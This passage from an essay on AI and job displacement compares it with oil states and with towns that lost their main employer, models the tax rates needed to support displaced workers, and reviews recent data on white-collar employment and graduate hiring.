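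Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats. Oman's ruler faced an organised movement that wanted to take over the national government, and he used oil money to win over the population. Oil states that faced this kind of threat had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than those that did not. Eibl and Hertog found no such benefit from separatist movements, probably because people who want their own country are harder to buy off with clinics and schools.

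Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take welfare away once the danger has passed, and that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a revolt hopeless. Eibl and Hertog's work gives some reason to doubt the point about welfare. They expect such programmes to last, because cutting them gives the ruler's opponents something to organise around. The point about weapons is more serious. If a government could put down any revolt without human soldiers, the threat of revolt that helped Omanis would disappear.

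Researchers also disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with their own past and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the data from the published version of that study and found that countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

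Andersen and Ross think this happened because governments took control of the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from developing countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or negotiated much better terms. If Andersen and Ross are right, a valuable resource does little political harm while private companies keep the profits, but does more once the government can fund itself from them. That complicates the case for taxing AI heavily, although private owners could have political influence too.

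The finding is about dictatorships that failed to become democracies, so it is much weaker evidence about whether an established democracy would collapse. Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept Norway as an exception but doubt that many countries could copy it.

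Some of the evidence that oil harms health and education is also weaker than it looks. Many studies compare oil states with countries that have the same income per person. Suppose a country with poor schools strikes oil and its income triples. These studies would compare it with countries that built good schools as they grew rich over several generations. The oil state would look like a failure even if its schools were improving. Eibl and Hertog cite a few studies that avoid this problem and find that resources improved human development.

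### Which predictions do the towns bear out?

If institutions look after people mainly because they need their work, then several things should happen in a town that loses its employer.

| Prediction | What happened in the towns |
|---|---|
| Employers stop looking after workers they no longer need | Mostly true. Cotton landowners withdrew their help after machines took over the harvest, and Pittston cut off its retirees' health care. |
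| Governments stop supporting residents | Mostly false. Britain paid incapacity benefits for decades, and Polish towns increased family benefits. |
| Public investment falls | Mixed. Northern Ontario towns put off large repairs, while Germany built universities in the Ruhr. |
| Residents depend on money that others control | True. Trustees cut off unemployed American miners, and Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance expire. |
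| Residents lose political influence | Mixed. British miners could no longer force the government to back down, but American miners got their pensions rescued. |

The continued public support is the hardest result to reconcile with the argument, because governments spent large sums on people whose work nobody needed. But taxes on everyone else's work still funded those governments. A closure shows what happens when a small part of a country stops being economically necessary, and the outcome could be very different when most of the country does.

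### Would there be work anywhere else?

After a closure, some workers can leave for places that are still hiring. The economist Michael Hicks thinks the same will be true of AI. The United States lost 7.9 million factory jobs between 1979 and 2009, but it gained several times as many jobs in other industries, and disposable income more than doubled after inflation. Hicks says the adjustment was smooth for the country as a whole but painful for parts of the Midwest. He expects AI to make people richer and their extra spending to create new jobs, but he also expects some places to lose badly.

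According to Hicks, about 70% of data centres in the United States process AI work for users outside the local area. Data centres need a lot of power and water but almost no workers, so a town with one would be like a mining town after mechanisation, with a valuable business on its land and few wages coming from it.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies automation, gives more weight to how cities use new technology. In Scientific American's *How 21st-Century Cities Can Avoid the Fate of 20th-Century Detroit*, he points out that Detroit and Manchester kept adopting new machines throughout their decline, but used them to make the same products with fewer people and did not develop enough new kinds of work. In 1977, average wages were slightly higher in Detroit than in New York, which had nearly gone bankrupt two years earlier. New York then moved into professional services and software,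 and Detroit's wages eventually fell below 60% of New York's. General Motors recovered after its 2009 bailout, but that did not keep Detroit from going bankrupt in 2013.

Frey has since become more worried about cities like New York. In *The 1970s gave us industrial decline. A.I. could bring something worse*, Frey (2025) warns that cities may be underestimating AI the way manufacturing towns once underestimated new machines. Software and professional services, which replaced New York's lost factory jobs, are among the kinds of work most exposed to AI.

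Hicks and Frey both assume that people will be better than machines at enough of the new work. Hicks expects AI to stay poor at subtle judgement, which is a risky assumption given how quickly AI is improving. Kulveit and colleagues note that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do more complex ones, whereas AI could learn the complex ones too. A displaced worker could then move to any city in the country and have the same problem. Even a milder shock could make moving less useful, as happened to American furniture workers when Chinese imports hit many factory towns at once.

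Some forecasts fall between these positions. In *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. The 11 million figure is rough, with a range of 6 to 16 million.

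### What if there are too few taxpayers?

Britain could afford to support its former miners because most other people still had jobs. Such support gets harder to afford as the share of displaced people grows.

Suppose everyone in a country earns the same wage, and AI then displaces a share of the workers, s. The government replaces 60% of their lost wages by taxing the people who still have jobs. The cost is 0.6 × s of the original wage bill, and the wages left to tax are 1 − s of it. The tax rate, t, is therefore:

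t = 0.6s ÷ (1 − s)

If AI displaces 1% of workers, supporting them requires an additional tax rate of 0.6%. That rate rises to 26% if AI displaces 30% of workers, and to 60% if it displaces half. It rises faster than the number of displaced workers because each lost job adds someone to support and removes a taxpayer.

The scheme would probably break down before displacement reached 50%. When 40% of workers are displaced, the tax rate is also 40%, so someone with a job keeps 60% of the wage, the same amount a displaced person receives. Beyond that point, workers would be financially better off losing their jobs.

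People may also work less as taxes rise. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

maximum revenue = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and software, and ε is the percentage by which people cut their work when a tax reduces the share of pay they keep by 1%. If capital gets 40% of income and ε is 0.5, a labour tax can raise at most 46% of national income. If capital's share rises to 80%, the limit falls to 18%. That revenue would have to support the displaced workers and pay for schools, hospitals and everything else the government funds.

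### Who owns the AI, and how much does it earn?

Taxing the income from AI changes these results a great deal. Suppose its owners earn a dollars for every dollar of wages that workers lose, and the government taxes this income at the same rate as wages. The rate becomes:

t = 0.6s ÷ (1 − s + as)

| Share of workers displaced | Tax on remaining earners only | AI earns as much as the lost wages (a = 1) | AI earns twice the lost wages (a = 2) |
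|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 6% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 90% | impossible | 54% | 28% |

If AI income matches the lost wages, the tax rate never rises above 60%, even when nobody has a job. If AI income is twice the lost wages, the tax rate never rises above 30%. A country could afford to support nearly everyone if AI were productive enough and the government could tax it. The coal industry of 1960 could not have come close to supporting its displaced miners this way.

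Competition could make AI income much smaller than the wages it replaces. If many companies sell similar AI, they will cut prices, and most of the benefit will go to their customers. The government would then collect less from the AI companies. But some goods would be cheaper, so displaced workers would need less money to live as well as before.

The government also has to be able to tax the owners. Lexington's council could not tax Tyson's national profits, and a country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign AI could have the same problem. Irwin and colleagues note that companies can avoid tax by moving ownership of their software to low-tax countries. They propose instead to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, in the country where people use the model. A 10% tax would raise 10 cents for that country's government on every $1 of usage.

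This could help countries with no AI companies of their own. But Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would presumably pay no token tax on it, so the tax could miss much of the AI that takes people's jobs. Drago and Laine also warn that a country that taxes AI heavily to support its people might fall behind countries that don't.

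A government could also own part of the AI industry, as Norway owns shares through its oil fund. Spending 3% of a fund worth $300,000 per person would give everyone $9,000 a year. But Norway built its fund from decades of oil revenue, and a country whose tax base was already shrinking would find it much harder to buy the shares.

### Does the state still need its people?

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if citizens live on payments from the state, they depend on it more while it depends on them less. Even a generous tax on AI would not solve this problem. In the table's last column, AI owners pay 46% of the tax when AI has displaced 30% of workers, and 95% when it has displaced 90%. At that point, the government would lose only 5% of the tax if everyone else stopped paying.

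Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue on average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They say oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and about 75% in Saudi Arabia. The source of revenue can only be a rough warning sign, because the two countries treat their citizens' political rights so differently.

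Residents of the closure towns benefited from public services that the government had good reasons to provide for people elsewhere. Britain still needed educated workers in London and Leeds, so it ran a national school system, and a miner's children in Durham could attend its schools too. If AI did most of the work everywhere, the government would not have this reason to fund schools anywhere.

But a small group of displaced people has less political power than a large one. Former miners usually got more from governments when a close election made their votes valuable. If AI displaced half of all workers, no party could win a national election while ignoring them. This is probably the best reason to expect a democracy to treat mass displacement more generously than it treated a few mining towns.

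Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes would count for less in such a country. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them and draft their laws, and AI-run police could stop protests before they start. A majority of voters could still replace the government, but the new one might have little control over what the state did. So it would matter a lot whether displaced people voted for protections before or after these changes. The coal miners negotiated their royalty while companies still needed them to dig, but once they were unemployed, they had much less success changing who benefited from it.

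### Would there be time to adjust?

Closures usually give people very little time. Tyson's workers had 60 days. The Ruhr's mines were an exception and took about 60 years to close. When a decline is slow, much of the job loss can come through retirement. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, one worker in 40 retires each year, so an employer that stops hiring can shrink by a quarter in ten years without layoffs.

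In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast AI improves. AI might design new drugs quickly, for example, but testing them in clinical trials would still take years. They expect AI to transform society and see existing institutions as an important source of stability, though one that needs serious reform.

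Firms do seem to be adopting AI unevenly. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by economists at Stanford University, reports that about 20% of American firms use AI, based on a Census Bureau survey. Most of them use it only occasionally or for only one or two business functions. In the same survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect on their number of workers, and as many reported gains as losses.

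If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments will have longer to build up funds, change taxes and retrain people. But Kulveit and colleagues see danger in slow change too, because each step can look reasonable and people may not object until they have little power left. They also expect employers and students to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make worthless, much as Lowell's mill owners stopped reinvesting in their old buildings.

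The towns offer some support for both views. The Ruhr's slow closures spared many miners a layoff, but the displacement of cotton workers in the American South took three decades and the slow pace did little to protect them. Time seems to help mainly when people have a union or a government that uses it on their behalf.

### The jobs nobody was hired for

In recent US data, the decline in white-collar jobs looks more like a hiring freeze than a plant closure. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. In *1m+ missing jobs*, written for Axios, Irwin and Brown (2026) report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. According to the researchers, most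 of the missing workers were never hired.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, a period that includes a deep recession. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* uses the steadier growth of 2015 to 2019 and finds a gap twice as large. The researchers also say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the missing jobs.

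Output has kept growing in many of these industries. In what Levanon calls the white-collar core, which includes finance and professional services, employment fell 1.9% from its November 2022 peak while production rose, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). This resembles coal mining in the late 1960s, when production was rising but companies needed far fewer miners, but the fall in white-collar employment has so far been far smaller.

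Other evidence suggests that AI has had little effect on total employment. The Stanford review found that since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. A University of Maryland analysis of 155 million job postings (2026) found no sign that AI was reducing overall demand for labour. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) described the wider job market in June as pretty healthy.

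These results don't rule out a problem for young people. Someone who has never had an office job can't be counted among unemployed office workers, and a graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared graduates by how exposed their degree subjects were to AI. For the most exposed, employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

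It is still hard to say how much of this AI caused. Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations began to fall around 2022, when AI systems could do much less and interest rates were rising. The Stanford review describes a study that, after accounting for other causes, found no notable decline among entry-level workers until 2024. By then, AI was a more plausible explanation.

Even if AI caused all 1.5 million missing jobs, that would be only about 1% of American employment. By the earlier formula, a tax of roughly 0.6% on everyone else's wages would replace 60% of the lost pay. The United States could easily afford this, but it would have trouble deciding whom to pay. After a plant closes, payments can go to the workers on the layoff list, but no such list exists for the people whom thousands of companies would have hired without AI.

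Most American protections for displaced workers apply when someone loses a job. A person who was never hired gets no notice or severance, and usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Teenagers in mining towns had the same problem after a closure. The white-collar workers who are never hired are also scattered across the country, with no union or town council to speak for them. But most probably live near other employers, and they haven't spent 20 years learning skills that only one plant needed, so each is likely to lose less than an older miner.

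Help for people whom AI may displace is at an early stage. RAISE US, founded by a former Democratic commerce secretary and a former Republican governor, has more than $500 million for education and training and is starting in four states. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its main partners. Companies that sell AI are therefore helping to design this support, but unlike the coal companies, they do not owe the people it serves a royalty under a union contract.

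Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would rather use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services than rely on cash payments. Irwin and Brown quote his argument that workers can demand better pay and conditions when they have several job offers. Publicly funded jobs would still depend on the government's willingness to pay for them, as they did in Gramatneusiedl. But if carers or teachers went on strike, many people would quickly notice, so these workers would have more bargaining power than people who only received a payment.
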